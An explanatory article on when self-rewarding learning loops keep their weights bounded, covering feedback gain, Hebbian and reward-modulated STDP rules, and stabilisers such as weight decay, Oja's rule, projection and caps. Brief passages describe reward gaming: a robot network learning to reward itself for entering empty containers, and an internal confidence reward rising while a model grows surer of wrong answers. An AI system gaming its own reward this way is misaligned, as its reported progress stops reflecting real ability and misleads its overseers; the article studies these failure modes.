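# Whether a reward-driven self-improvement loop stays bounded: weight norms, feedback gain and runaway self-modification

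## What is a reward-driven self-improvement loop, and what does it mean for it to stay bounded?

A reward-driven self-improvement loop is a learning system that changes its own weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, to raise a score it computes itself. Such loops are a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score for the attempt (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Usually a person, a game or a test supplies the reward. When the system supplies it instead, each change to the weights can also change the rewards that drive the next change.

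Engineers have studied feedback loops of this kind for a century. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a special case of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, because action, reward and update form the same cycle of sensing, computing and acting that control theory analyses. A system that rewards itself can behave like a thermostat, whose feedback holds a room near a set temperature, or like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, whose feedback turns a faint hum into a howl.

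### The loop in four steps

The system acts, for instance by answering a mathematics problem. It scores the result with an internal reward, which it computes from its own state or outputs. It then changes its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely, and acts again with the new weights. The system multiplies each update by a small number called the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the weights move by a tenth of the update computed from the reward.

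Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, built a loop of this form. Their method, Intuitor, pays a language model for its own confidence. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. For each problem the model writes seven candidate solutions, and Intuitor measures how far the probabilities behind each solution lie from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V entries and a solution of n tokens, the score is

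S = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of entry j at position i. Intuitor then compares each solution's score with the average of the seven, and shifts the weights towards the solutions above the average and away from those below it. The next batch of problems goes to the altered model. No step consults a correct answer, and Zhao and colleagues call the arrangement a "self-reinforcing learning loop".

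In a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score rises without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero. This does not by itself make the updates unbounded, because Intuitor divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The updates therefore depend only on how the seven solutions score relative to one another.

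The third step matters for what counts as this kind of loop, because only a change that persists can feed the next round of changes. A model that rereads and corrects its own draft improves the draft, but its weights stay the same, so it starts the next task where it started the last one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates such revision from training on self-generated data or rewards, which makes a lasting change to the weights.

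### Internal and external reward

An external reward is a score set by something the system does not control. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that takes its reward from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A network with 3 billion weights proposes tactics, which are small steps of a proof, and a search program tries them out in Lean. The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better. An attempt ends with a verified proof, a verified disproof or a timeout. The network then trains on these outcomes and tries again.

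AlphaProof and Intuitor both act, score, update and act again, so the difference lies in the scoring. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which also trains a model to prove theorems in Lean, writes its reward in one line:

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

That formula doesn't include the weights. Training changes which proofs the model proposes, but a given proof gets the same score before and after an update. Intuitor's score, by contrast, depends on the probabilities p, which come from the weights. The same solution can therefore score higher after an update only because the model has become more confident in it.

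He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, make the same distinction between rewards from the model and rewards from outside it, and they note that a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. They also class majority voting as an internal reward. In that method, the model answers one question many times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer, so the votes all come from the same model and are not independent opinions.

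The standard rule classes a reward as internal or external by whether the agent controls it, not by where it is computed. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, assigns to the environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. An animal presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but the chapter still counts them as external because the reward defines the task and must therefore be beyond the agent's power to change at will. A reward for confidence weakens this rule without quite abolishing it. Intuitor's model cannot set its confidence to any value at once, but training shifts that confidence gradually, and the reward reinforces the shift.

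An external reward covers only what the checker checks. For AlphaProof, a separate language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Lean certifies that a proof fits the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the original problem. Hubert and colleagues point out, however, that even a poor translation is a valid formal problem to practise on.

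### The smallest model of the loop

A model with a single weight can show how such a loop grows or shrinks. Let w(t) be the weight at step t. Suppose the reward increases the weight in proportion to its current size, because a larger weight produces more of the rewarded activity, which strengthens the weight further. The constant of proportionality, g, is the feedback gain. In general, feedback gain is how much a small increase in a quantity adds to that quantity after one trip round the loop. In this model, raising w by 1 raises the next reward-driven increase by g, before the learning rate scales it down.

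Against the push stands a stabilising term, which is a part of the update rule that a designer adds to oppose growth. The simplest is a leak, also known as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Write λ for its strength and η for the learning rate. The new weight is the old weight plus η times the push gw, minus η times the leak λw, or

w(t+1) = [1 + η(g − λ)]w(t).

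Each step multiplies the weight by the number in square brackets, so that number determines whether the weight stays bounded. With η = 0.1 and g = 1, the reward adds 10% of the weight at each step, and a leak of λ = 0.8 removes 8%.

| Leak λ | Multiplier per step | Weight after 350 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.02 | about 1,020 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | about 0.0008 |

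Growth of 2% a step is barely noticeable over ten steps but multiplies the weight about a thousandfold over 350. A lower learning rate delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. At η = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, the weight grows 1% a step and takes about 700 steps to increase a thousandfold. The sign of g − λ determines whether the weight grows or decays, and the learning rate determines how fast.

That holds while the steps are small. A leak can also be too strong. With the same η and g, a leak of λ = 25 gives a multiplier of −1.4, so the weight overshoots zero at every step and its size grows by 40% each time. The weight shrinks towards zero only for leaks between 1 and 21. *Stability*, a chapter of James Roberge's textbook on electronic feedback, traces most instability in control circuits to this kind of overshoot. Corrections arrive late, and if the overcorrection is larger than the original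 error, the errors grow. In one of the chapter's example amplifiers, the signal settles if the gain is below 8, swings steadily at exactly 8, and swings ever more widely above 8.

An unstable loop can run away without a deliberate push. A weight of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the gain, but noise can move it off zero. *Stability* notes that the instability of a physical circuit becomes apparent even with no input, because there is always some noise to amplify. Learning systems also have plenty of noise, from random starting weights to the random choice of training examples.

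The model leaves out a lot, including that a real network has many weights and that the gain differs between combinations of them. In the model, unless gain and leak match exactly, the weight either grows without limit or decays to zero and loses whatever it had learned. To settle at a useful size, a loop needs a gain that falls, or a leak that rises, as the weight grows.

### Bounded, divergent, collapsed

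When a network has many weights, researchers usually track the weight norm, a single number for their overall size. The most common version is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with two weights of 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. The norm is bounded if it always stays below some finite limit, and it diverges if it eventually passes every limit. Chen and colleagues use "bounded" differently, to describe self-refinement against a fixed outside evaluator. They contrast this with open-ended self-improvement, where the standard of judgement also changes.

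A loop can stay bounded without settling into the behavior its designer wanted. According to *Stability*, signals in an unstable electronic circuit grow exponentially until some nonlinearity limits them. The circuit then either saturates, staying at its limit, or oscillates at a constant amplitude, called a limit cycle. Similarly, a learning system whose weights have stopped growing may have found a good solution, or it may have reached a cap.

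Divergence comes in different speeds. With a constant gain above the leak, the weight grows exponentially: it passes every limit eventually but is finite at every moment. If the gain itself rises with the weight, growth can be much faster. Suppose that the rate of growth equals the square of the present size, dw/dt = w². Starting from w₀, the solution is

w(t) = w₀ / (1 − w₀t),

which reaches infinity at t = 1/w₀. A weight that starts at 1 gets there at time 1, and a weight that starts at 2 needs only half as long. This is finite-time blow-up, divergence that arrives at a definite moment.

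A computer updates weights in separate steps, so a weight never reaches infinity, but it can still grow extremely fast. Take w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.1w(t)², starting from 1. The first ten steps would not look alarming, because the weight only rises to about 6, but it is about 16,000 after fifteen steps and above 10 trillion after seventeen.

Collapse is a different kind of failure, in which a model's behaviour loses variety. For example, the model may give one answer with near certainty whether or not it is right. Accuracy may also fall, but it doesn't have to, since a model that has settled on a single correct answer to a question has collapsed on that question without becoming less accurate.

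### Four things that can fail

Talk of a self-improving system "running away" can refer to any of four things, and each has its own measurement.

| What can fail | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weight norm | The norm grows past every limit, or shrinks until nothing learned remains |
| Reward estimates | Predicted reward against reward received | Predictions climb while the reward does not |
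| Behaviour | The variety of outputs | One output crowds out the rest |
| Ability | Results on outside tests | Results fall, or each gain makes the next one easier and progress accelerates out of control |

Any one of them can fail while the others appear fine. For example, if a network picks whichever option its final layer scores highest, multiplying all the weights in that layer by ten increases the norm but doesn't change any of the network's choices. The damage may show only later, when the network has to learn something new, because an update of a given size now changes its weights by a smaller proportion. That proportion is the effective learning rate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) lists its decline, as the norm grows, among the suspected reasons that a network gradually loses the ability to learn.

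Reward estimates need a separate row because many systems predict reward as well as receive it. AlphaProof's network, for example, estimates the future reward from any point in a proof, and the search relies on that estimate before Lean verifies the proof. These predictions can be badly wrong without visibly affecting behaviour. An agent might predict about 10,000 points for every move in a game where the maximum score is 100, but if it overestimates every move by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly and plays well.

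A network's behaviour can collapse even when its weights are small. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the gaps between scores. With two options, a gap of 9.2 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99.99%. A cap on the weight norm therefore does not protect variety if it still allows a gap that large.

Ability is the least closely tied to the size of the weights. Swapping the weights 3 and 4 in the two-weight network leaves the norm at 5, but the network may then behave quite differently. A system could therefore become much more or much less capable while its norm stays constant. It could also become less capable while its internal reward rises, if the reward increases with confidence and the model becomes more confident in wrong answers.

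A proof that a loop is stable must specify which quantity it bounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses language models that train on their own judgements, and proves that for a small enough learning-rate parameter, the policy condition number converges exponentially fast to a finite value. That number describes the model's policy, which is its rule for choosing outputs, and bounding it does not by itself bound the weight norm.

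## Why do weights run away when reward strengthens whatever was active?

The single-weight model above took its feedback gain as given. In models of the brain, the gain comes from a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949: when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. A neuron fires by sending out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, and a connection's weight sets how strongly each spike pushes the receiving neuron towards firing. A stronger connection therefore makes the two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the connection again. Chistiakova, Bannon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* that the feedback also works in reverse. A weakened connection contributes to fewer spikes, so it has fewer chances to recover.

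### Growth in every direction

Take a neuron whose output v is the weighted sum of its inputs, v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, or v = w·u for short. Hebb's rule changes each weight in proportion to the product of its own input and the output:

dw/dt = ηvu.

The output itself depends on the weights. Substituting w·u for v, and averaging over many inputs while the weights change slowly, gives

dw/dt = ηCw.

Each entry Cᵢⱼ of the matrix C is the average of uᵢuⱼ, which measures how much inputs i and j are active together. Rao reaches the same equation in slightly different notation in lecture slides.

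This is the single-weight model with the matrix C in place of the gain g. Some combinations of weights, called the eigenvectors of C, change in size but not in proportions when multiplied by C. The factor by which each one's size changes is its eigenvalue, which acts as its feedback gain. A correlation matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, according to lecture slides from Texas A&M University. Hebb's rule therefore never shrinks a combination of weights, and every combination with a positive eigenvalue grows exponentially.

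Suppose a neuron has two inputs that tend to be active together, with C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. One eigenvector of C has equal weights and an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the other has opposite weights and an eigenvalue of 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight component along the first eigenvector grows by a factor of 1.15 per step, and the component along the second by 1.05. After 50 steps, they have grown about 1,080-fold and 11-fold.

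If the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4, they reach about 543 and 541, and the weight norm rises from 0.72 to about 766. As they grow, the first weight goes from being 50% larger than the second to less than half a percent larger.

Slides from the University of Washington show that the combination of weights with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates, whatever the starting point. This can be useful because that combination is the direction in which the inputs vary most. A variant called Oja's rule finds the same direction while keeping the length of the weight vector steady. Under Hebb's plain rule the length never stabilizes, and Braun (2021), in *Lecture 06 Hebbian plasticity 2020*, describes the dynamics as unstable and without a steady state.

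Weights can still run away if the rule weakens connections as well as strengthening them. One variant in Rao's slides strengthens a connection when its input is above a threshold and weakens it when the input is below. If the threshold is the average input, a covariance matrix replaces the correlation matrix, but the covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues either.

Spiking neurons behave similarly. Most simulations of them use spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a version of Hebb's rule in which a connection strengthens if the incoming spike arrives just before the neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. Chistiakova and colleagues describe a model neuron with 100 inputs, each firing about once a second. With strengthening and weakening evenly matched, every weight reached the model's upper limit within 100 simulated seconds, and the neuron's firing rate rose from 1.8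 to 6.3 spikes a second. With the rule tilted towards weakening, about 40% of the weights fell to zero. The neuron was almost silent after 150 seconds, even though its inputs were by then firing three times as often.

Capping the weights does not guarantee stable learning in a network either. In *Unsupervised Learning of Persistent and Sequential Activity*, Pereira and Brunel (2020) applied a Hebbian rule with a maximum weight to groups of neurons that excite one another. The network could not stably learn to hold or replay a pattern of activity without a further stabilising mechanism.

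### Reward as a third factor

Hebb's rule has two factors, the activity of the sending neuron and that of the receiving neuron, and neither depends on whether the activity did any good. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, review rules that add a third factor, usually a signal that reaches many connections at once. In the brain, the chemical dopamine is the leading candidate. The basic form is

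dw/dt = M × H,

where H is the Hebbian term, meaning recent joint activity at the connection, and M is the signal. Because a reward usually arrives after the activity that earned it, each connection keeps a fading record of its joint activity, called an eligibility trace. In the simulations below, the trace typically fades over about half a second or a few seconds.

Suppose M is simply the reward R. The average of a product equals the covariance of its two factors plus the product of their averages, so the average update is

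⟨Δw⟩ = η[Cov(R, H) + ⟨R⟩⟨H⟩].

The covariance is positive if the connection tends to be active when the reward is high, and negative if it tends to be active when the reward is low, so this part of the update produces the learning. The product of the averages contains no information about which activity led to the reward, and it strengthens the connection whenever the average reward and the average Hebbian term are both positive.

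The drift can easily outweigh the learning. For example, two connections might each be active in half of all trials, with H equal to 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Activity at one raises the reward from 0.6 to 1, and activity at the other lowers it from 1 to 0.6. The average reward is 0.8 in both cases.

| Average update, before the learning rate | Helpful connection | Harmful connection |
|---|---|---|
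| Covariance | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average reward × average activity | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Total after subtracting 0.8 from the reward | +0.1 | −0.1 |

With the raw reward, the harmful connection grows too. Subtracting the expected reward removes the drift by making the average signal zero. The covariance stays the same because subtracting a constant from a quantity doesn't affect how it varies.

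In the linear neuron, ⟨H⟩ is Cw, so the drift is Hebbian growth multiplied by the average reward. In the two-input example, an average reward of 0.5 halves the growth rates, but the dominant combination still grows about 37-fold in 50 steps.

### How much drift a network can tolerate

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010) tested this split in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*. In their simulation, five neurons shared 50 inputs and had to respond to a fixed one-second pattern by firing at particular moments. After each of 5,000 trials, every connection received the same signal, equal to the reward for that trial minus a running average of recent rewards, plus an offset that the researchers chose. The offset determined the average signal, and therefore the amount of drift.

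One of their rules, R-STDP, multiplies ordinary STDP by the reward signal. An offset of about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation was enough to stop it from learning the task. With a negative offset of about 40%, the neurons performed worse after training than before. Lowering the learning rate and running 80,000 trials did not help, which is consistent with the equation, since the learning rate multiplies both the drift and the covariance. The timing of the errors also suggested drift. With a positive offset the neurons fired too early, as they do under STDP without any reward, and with a negative offset they fired too late.

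A second rule, R-max, avoids the problem by changing H instead of R. It counts a neuron's spikes relative to the number expected from its voltage at the time, so the average of H is zero, and so is its product with the average reward. R-max learned despite sizeable offsets. Its performance declined as the offset grew, but a lower learning rate largely compensated, which suggests that the remaining problem was noise.

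The R-STDP weights had fixed limits of 0 and 1, so they could not diverge in this experiment, but the drift still ruined what the network learned.

A single running average is also not enough once there is more than one task. Suppose pattern A currently earns 0.5 on average and pattern B earns 0.7. If the two appear equally often, the shared average is 0.6, so the signal averages −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B. The two patterns then drift in opposite directions, which widens the gap between their rewards and increases the drift. In one run with two patterns, R-STDP improved for about 4,000 trials while the rewards happened to stay close. Then a small gap opened, and performance fell to its starting level and did not recover.

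R-STDP learned both patterns when it kept a separate average for each, and in further tests it learned at least 32 patterns at once. Intuitor, the language-model method described earlier, also keeps a separate average for each problem. Frémaux and colleagues argue that a brain could not use R-STDP to train the predictor of expected reward, because R-STDP needs accurate predictions before it can learn.

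Drift can also be useful. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a model by Eugene Izhikevich in which rewards are always positive but the average Hebbian term is slightly negative. The product of the average reward and the average Hebbian term pushes every weight slightly downwards, and only the connection whose activity triggers the reward has a large enough covariance between the two to grow.

### When the reward rises with the output

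So far the average reward has been a number that the weights don't affect. In a system that rewards itself, a larger output may bring a larger reward. Take a neuron with one weight and a steady input of 1, so that its output is w, and let the reward be k times the output. The Hebbian term is also w, so the update is ηk·w·w, or

dw/dt = aw², with a = ηk.

The weight now enters the update twice, once through the activity and once through the reward. This causes the finite-time blow-up described earlier, in which a weight starting at w₀ reaches infinity at t = 1/(a·w₀). With a = 0.01 and w₀ = 1, that happens at t = 100. The weight takes 50 units of time to double from 1 to 2, then 25 to reach 4, and 12.5 to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, rather than equally long as under exponential growth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

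Subtracting the expected reward slows this growth but does not bound it. Suppose the output is w plus random noise with variance σ², and the baseline always equals the current average reward, kw. The weight's average growth then depends on the covariance between activity and reward. Noise that raises the output also raises the reward, so this covariance is positive and equals kσ². If σ² is constant, the weight grows linearly. If the neuron fires at random, so that the variance of its spike count equals the average count, the covariance is kw and the weight grows exponentially. In both cases the weight diverges as long as more output keeps bringing more reward.

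Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, simulated a loop of this kind. They were modelling an experiment in which monkeys earned food by raising the firing rate of one of their own neurons. The simulated network had 4,000 neurons, and each spike from one chosen neuron sent a reward signal to all 142,813 connections between excitatory neurons. Over 20 simulated minutes, the chosen neuron's rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes a second, while the other neurons' rates stayed largely unchanged.

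The network remained stable partly because the reward averaged zero. Each of the chosen neuron's spikes produced a short positive pulse of reward followed by a long negative tail that cancelled it. If another neuron's firing was unrelated to the chosen neuron's, it did not covary with the reward, so that neuron's weights did not drift. The chosen neuron's firing did covary positively with the reward. Legenstein and colleagues clipped all weights at a maximum because, as they note, the rule can in principle produce unbounded growth. Their simulation shows that reward can strengthen one neuron's inputs without disturbing the rest of a large network, but it doesn't show how the chosen neuron's weights would have behaved without that maximum.

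Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, object that the model relies too heavily on the zero average. Without it, they argue, the weights would grow or decay unstably even if no reward ever arrived. It is also unclear whether the brain has such a zero point. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which connections in the rat hippocampus changed without dopamine, although connections in the striatum did not change when a drug blocked their dopamine receptors.

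Balancing strengthening against weakening at the normal level of reward would stop the drift, but ordinary R-STDP could then not reinforce the neuron, because reward multiplies both equally and they still cancel. Kerr and colleagues instead let reward boost strengthening more than weakening. In their analysis, this raises the rewarded neuron's firing rate, and the average weight has a stable resting value over a broad range of settings. The weights can still run away if the reward is strong enough to turn weakening into strengthening.

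### Learners that forage

When a network controls a simulated animal, its growing weights affect what the animal does. *A Spiking Network Model of Decision Making Employing Rewarded STDP* (Skorheim, Lonjers and Bazhenov, 2014) describes an animal that saw a 7-by-7 patch of its surroundings, moved one square at a time and received a reward whenever it found food. After millions of moves, most versions did nearly as well as a fixed strategy of heading for the closest food within three squares.

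That success depended on a mechanism that held each output neuron's total incoming weight steady. When the researchers removed it, the totals fell very low or rose very high, and the animal wandered at random or circled. In a simplified version with a hard limit on each weight, the weights split into two groups at opposite extremes, and performance was very low.

In that model the reward for finding food came from outside the network. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Neurally Controlled Robot Using Dopamine Modulated STDP*, Evans (2015) simulated a two-wheeled robot whose own network produced the reward signal. The robot had 160 spiking neurons, 40 of which released dopamine, most strongly when the robot touched food. Dopamine multiplied the eligibility traces, so it strengthened whichever connections had been active just before. In an arena with 20 pieces of food, the robot learned to steer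 towards them in all 50 runs of 1,000 seconds. It collected 1,418 pieces on average, compared with 269 for a robot that moved at random.

Learning to approach food led to more food, more dopamine and further strengthening. The connections for steering towards food reached their maximum after about 100 seconds on average. Evans, who calls STDP "an inherently unstable mechanism", had capped each excitatory weight, which measures how far one spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage, at 4 millivolts. Evans also grouped the learning connections by function and lowered every weight in a group by 0.1 whenever the group's average passed 2 millivolts.

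Another experiment isolated the effect of drift on behaviour. The robot could not turn sharply, so it sometimes circled a piece of food without reaching it. Evans started it in such an orbit and ran it for 40 seconds, 20 times. With a slightly negative background level of dopamine, the connections that kept it turning gradually weakened, and it escaped every time, after 5.1 seconds on average. With an equally small positive level, it never escaped, because the background dopamine kept reinforcing the circling even though no food was arriving.

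In a harder version, the food was inside containers, and the robot could also learn to release dopamine on entering one. This was useful because the food itself came too late to reinforce the turn towards the container, but it also let the network strengthen its own source of reward. Evans describes how this could go wrong in an empty container. If a dopamine neuron fires by chance just after the touch sensor, the dopamine strengthens the connection between them, and the sensor becomes more likely to trigger dopamine the next time. The robot could end up rewarding itself for entering empty containers.

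To break the loop, Evans let the dopamine level rise only when more than five dopamine neurons fired within the same millisecond, which rarely happened by chance. With this threshold, the robot learned to approach food containers in 95% of trials. Evans suggests that much slower learning would also have worked, because one chance pairing would then barely affect the odds of another, and a later pairing in the opposite order would probably undo its effect. The threshold let the robot learn much faster than that.

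## Which added terms keep the weights bounded, and what do they cost?

Evans's robot kept its weights bounded with a cap and a rule that lowered whole groups of weights together. Designers can also use several other methods, but all of them restrict what a system can learn or remember, and some work only against certain kinds of growth.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is the leak from the single-weight model. If p is the push that learning gives a weight, in either direction, and λ is again the strength of the leak, then

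dw/dt = p − λw.

Suppose the push never exceeds some size M in either direction. A weight larger than M/λ then loses more to the leak than the push can add, so it falls towards M/λ or below it. With M = 1 and λ = 0.1, this threshold is 10, and a weight of 20 loses 2 per unit of time while gaining at most 1.

This is a Lyapunov argument, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The idea is to find a quantity that must fall whenever the weights are large. If such a quantity exists, the weights cannot keep growing, even if nobody can work out their exact path. Here a convenient choice is V = ½w², which changes at the rate

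dV/dt = wp − λw² ≤ |w|(M − λ|w|).

The right-hand side is negative whenever |w| is above M/λ. The argument also works for a whole network if |w| stands for the weight norm and M limits the length of the combined push. It requires only that the push stay within M, even when the system computes its own reward.

The leak causes forgetting, because a weight that receives no push loses half its size every 0.69/λ units of time, or about every 7 units at λ = 0.1. It also causes bias. If learning pulls a weight towards a useful value w*, so that p = w* − w, the weight settles at w*/(1 + λ), which is 20% too low at λ = 0.25. A weaker leak reduces both problems but raises the bound M/λ.

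### When decay fails

Under Hebb's rule the push grows with the weights, so no fixed M limits it. As in the single-weight model, a weak leak doesn't stop the growth and a strong one erases what the neuron has learned. In the two-input neuron, the two combinations of weights grew at rates of 1.5 and 0.5. With a leak of 1, the first still grows at a rate of 0.5, and with a leak of 2, both shrink to zero.

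Decay is less reliable still when reward rises with output and the push grows as the square of the weight:

dw/dt = aw² − λw.

The push and the leak balance at w = λ/a. Below that value, the leak is stronger and the weight decays toward zero. Above it, the push is stronger, and the gap widens as the weight grows. The quantity V = ½w² now changes at the rate w²(aw − λ), which is positive when w > λ/a, so the Lyapunov argument cannot show that large weights stay bounded.

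Rewriting the equation in terms of 1/w makes it linear, and gives the time at which a weight starting at w₀ above the threshold reaches infinity:

t = (1/λ) ln[aw₀ / (aw₀ − λ)].

With a = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

| Starting weight | With the leak | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | decays to zero | blows up at t = 2.5 |
| 0.5 | stays at 0.5 | blows up at t = 2 |
| 0.51 | blows up at t ≈ 7.9 | blows up at t ≈ 1.96 |
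| 1 | blows up at t ≈ 1.39 | blows up at t = 1 |
| 2 | blows up at t ≈ 0.58 | blows up at t = 0.5 |

The leak barely delays the blow-up of a weight that is well above the threshold. A stronger leak raises the threshold but doesn't remove it, and a burst of noise could still push a weight past it. A system's weights might therefore stay small for a long time and then diverge without any change to its settings.

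More realistic learning rules also have thresholds like this. *Models of Metaplasticity* (Yger and Gilson, 2015) reduces several spike-based rules to equations for a neuron's average weight. One of them is triplet STDP, in which strengthening depends on groups of three spikes instead of pairs. With the paper's example settings and inputs that fire once a second, the average weight changes in proportion to 0.05w² − 0.1w. It decays if it starts below 2 and grows without bound if it starts above 2.

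Clipping the push restores the bound because it gives the push a maximum size, M. In the example with a = 1 and λ = 0.5, a weight that starts at 1 and receives a push of at most 2 settles at 4. This value is M/λ, so the final weight depends on the designer's choice of M and λ and not on the task.

The alternative is a penalty that increases faster with the weight than the growth term does. Yger and Gilson describe a penalty of αwⁿ and note that n ≥ 2 is enough for ordinary STDP, where the average weight grows in proportion to itself. Growth proportional to w² needs n > 2. With n = 3, dw/dt = aw² − αw³, and the weight settles at a/α from any positive starting value.

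### Oja's rule

The rule that the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja proposed combines Hebb's rule with a penalty of this kind. For a neuron with inputs u and output v = w·u,

dw/dt = ηv(u − vw).

The term ηvu is Hebb's rule. The term ηv²w is a leak whose strength depends on the output, so doubling the weights makes the leak four times as strong. Multiplying both sides by 2w, and using the fact that w·u = v, gives the change in the squared norm:

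d‖w‖²/dt = 2ηv²(1 − ‖w‖²).

The right-hand side is positive when the norm is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, so the norm moves towards 1 as long as the neuron keeps producing output. The two-input neuron's weights, which passed 540 under Hebb's plain rule, would both end up near 0.71.

Because the rule fixes the overall size of the weights, the neuron can learn which combination of inputs to respond to, but not how strongly to respond. The neuron also loses every combination except the dominant one. In the two-input example, the weaker combination shrinks from 20% of the dominant one's size to about 0.2%.

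If a reward signal R multiplies the whole rule, it also multiplies the right-hand side of the norm equation. A positive R still moves the norm towards 1, but a negative R moves it away from 1, so a norm already above 1 grows. Subtracting the expected reward, the standard remedy for drift, makes the signal negative much of the time. Whether the norm returns to 1 on average then depends on whether rewards tend to be higher when the output is large.

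The designer can avoid this by applying the reward only to the Hebbian term:

d‖w‖²/dt = 2ηv²(R − ‖w‖²).

The squared norm now moves towards R, so it stays bounded if R is bounded. If the system can raise its own reward, whether the norm stays bounded depends on how steeply the reward rises with output. For a neuron with one weight and a steady input of 1, a reward of kv gives dw/dt = ηw²(k − w), and the weight settles at k. A reward of kv² gives dw/dt = η(k − 1)w³, and the weight blows up if k is above 1.

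### Projection, normalisation and caps

A projection enforces the limit directly. After each update, the system rescales the weights to a chosen norm ρ:

w ← ρw/‖w‖.

Rescaling the weights to norm ρ after every update keeps them on a sphere of radius ρ, while rescaling only when the norm exceeds ρ keeps them inside a ball of that radius. If ρ is 1, weights of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. The bound holds for any finite update, including one that grows as the square of the weights, because rescaling removes the excess before the next step.

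The designer has to choose the radius ρ without knowing the solution. If the best weights have a norm of 8 and ρ is 5, training can't reach them. A sphere is stricter than a ball because it also enlarges weights that ought to be small, but its fixed norm prevents the effective learning rate from falling as it would if the norm grew. Projection also doesn't make the weights settle, since they can circle on the sphere indefinitely or press against the edge of the ball.

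Many models of neurons hold the sum of the weights constant instead of the norm. Chistiakova and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Multiplicative normalisation scales every weight by the same factor, and subtractive normalisation subtracts the same amount from each. If two weights start at 0.6 and 0.4 and learning adds 0.2 to the first, the multiplicative method gives 0.67 and 0.33, and the subtractive method gives 0.7 and 0.3.

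In both cases the second weight falls even though nothing happened at that connection. The resulting competition helps a neuron specialise, but learning one thing also weakens others. Normalisation keeps the total from running away, but not the individual weights. Chistiakova and colleagues point out that training typically leaves the winning weights bunched at their maximum and the rest near zero.

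A hard cap limits each weight separately, with w ← min(w, w_max). If a network has n weights between zero and w_max, the norm cannot exceed w_max√n. This limit is loose for a large network, because a million weights capped at 1 can still have a norm of 1,000. The larger drawback is that capping can erase information. When all 100 connections of the simulated neuron in the previous section reached the cap, their weights no longer distinguished useful inputs from useless ones.

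A soft cap makes strengthening relatively weaker, or weakening relatively stronger, as a weight grows. This lets weights settle below the maximum, but according to Yger and Gilson it can gather them all around one middling value. In one set of simulations, they gave a neuron two groups of inputs that fired at the same rate but differed in how strongly they were correlated. Under ordinary STDP, the weight of the less correlated group fell to zero. With a soft cap, the two groups' weights separated much less, so the neuron was worse at picking out the more informative inputs.

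### The sliding threshold

Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed a rule, now known as BCM, that strengthens active connections when a neuron's output is above a threshold θ and weakens them when it is below:

dw/dt = ηuv(v − θ).

The threshold follows the recent average of v². If the output doubles, the threshold eventually quadruples, so an output that once led to strengthening now leads to weakening. For a neuron with one weight and a steady input of 1, both v and w are the same number and θ settles at w². The rule then becomes

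dw/dt = ηw²(1 − w),

and the weight settles at 1. The brake is again cubic and the push quadratic.

That calculation assumes the threshold keeps up with the output. In simulations by Yger and Gilson, the weights oscillated even when the threshold adapted as fast as they did.

BCM also controls the neuron's output rather than its weights. If two inputs are always equal, weights of 1,000 and −999 produce the same output as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule does not reduce the larger pair. The neuron would behave normally until the two inputs differed slightly, and then its output would change greatly.

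### What a leak costs an adaptive controller

Control engineers have studied the side effects of a leak for decades. In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, because its designer does not know the exact properties of the machine it controls. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces much of the early interest to autopilots for aircraft that had to fly in widely varying conditions.

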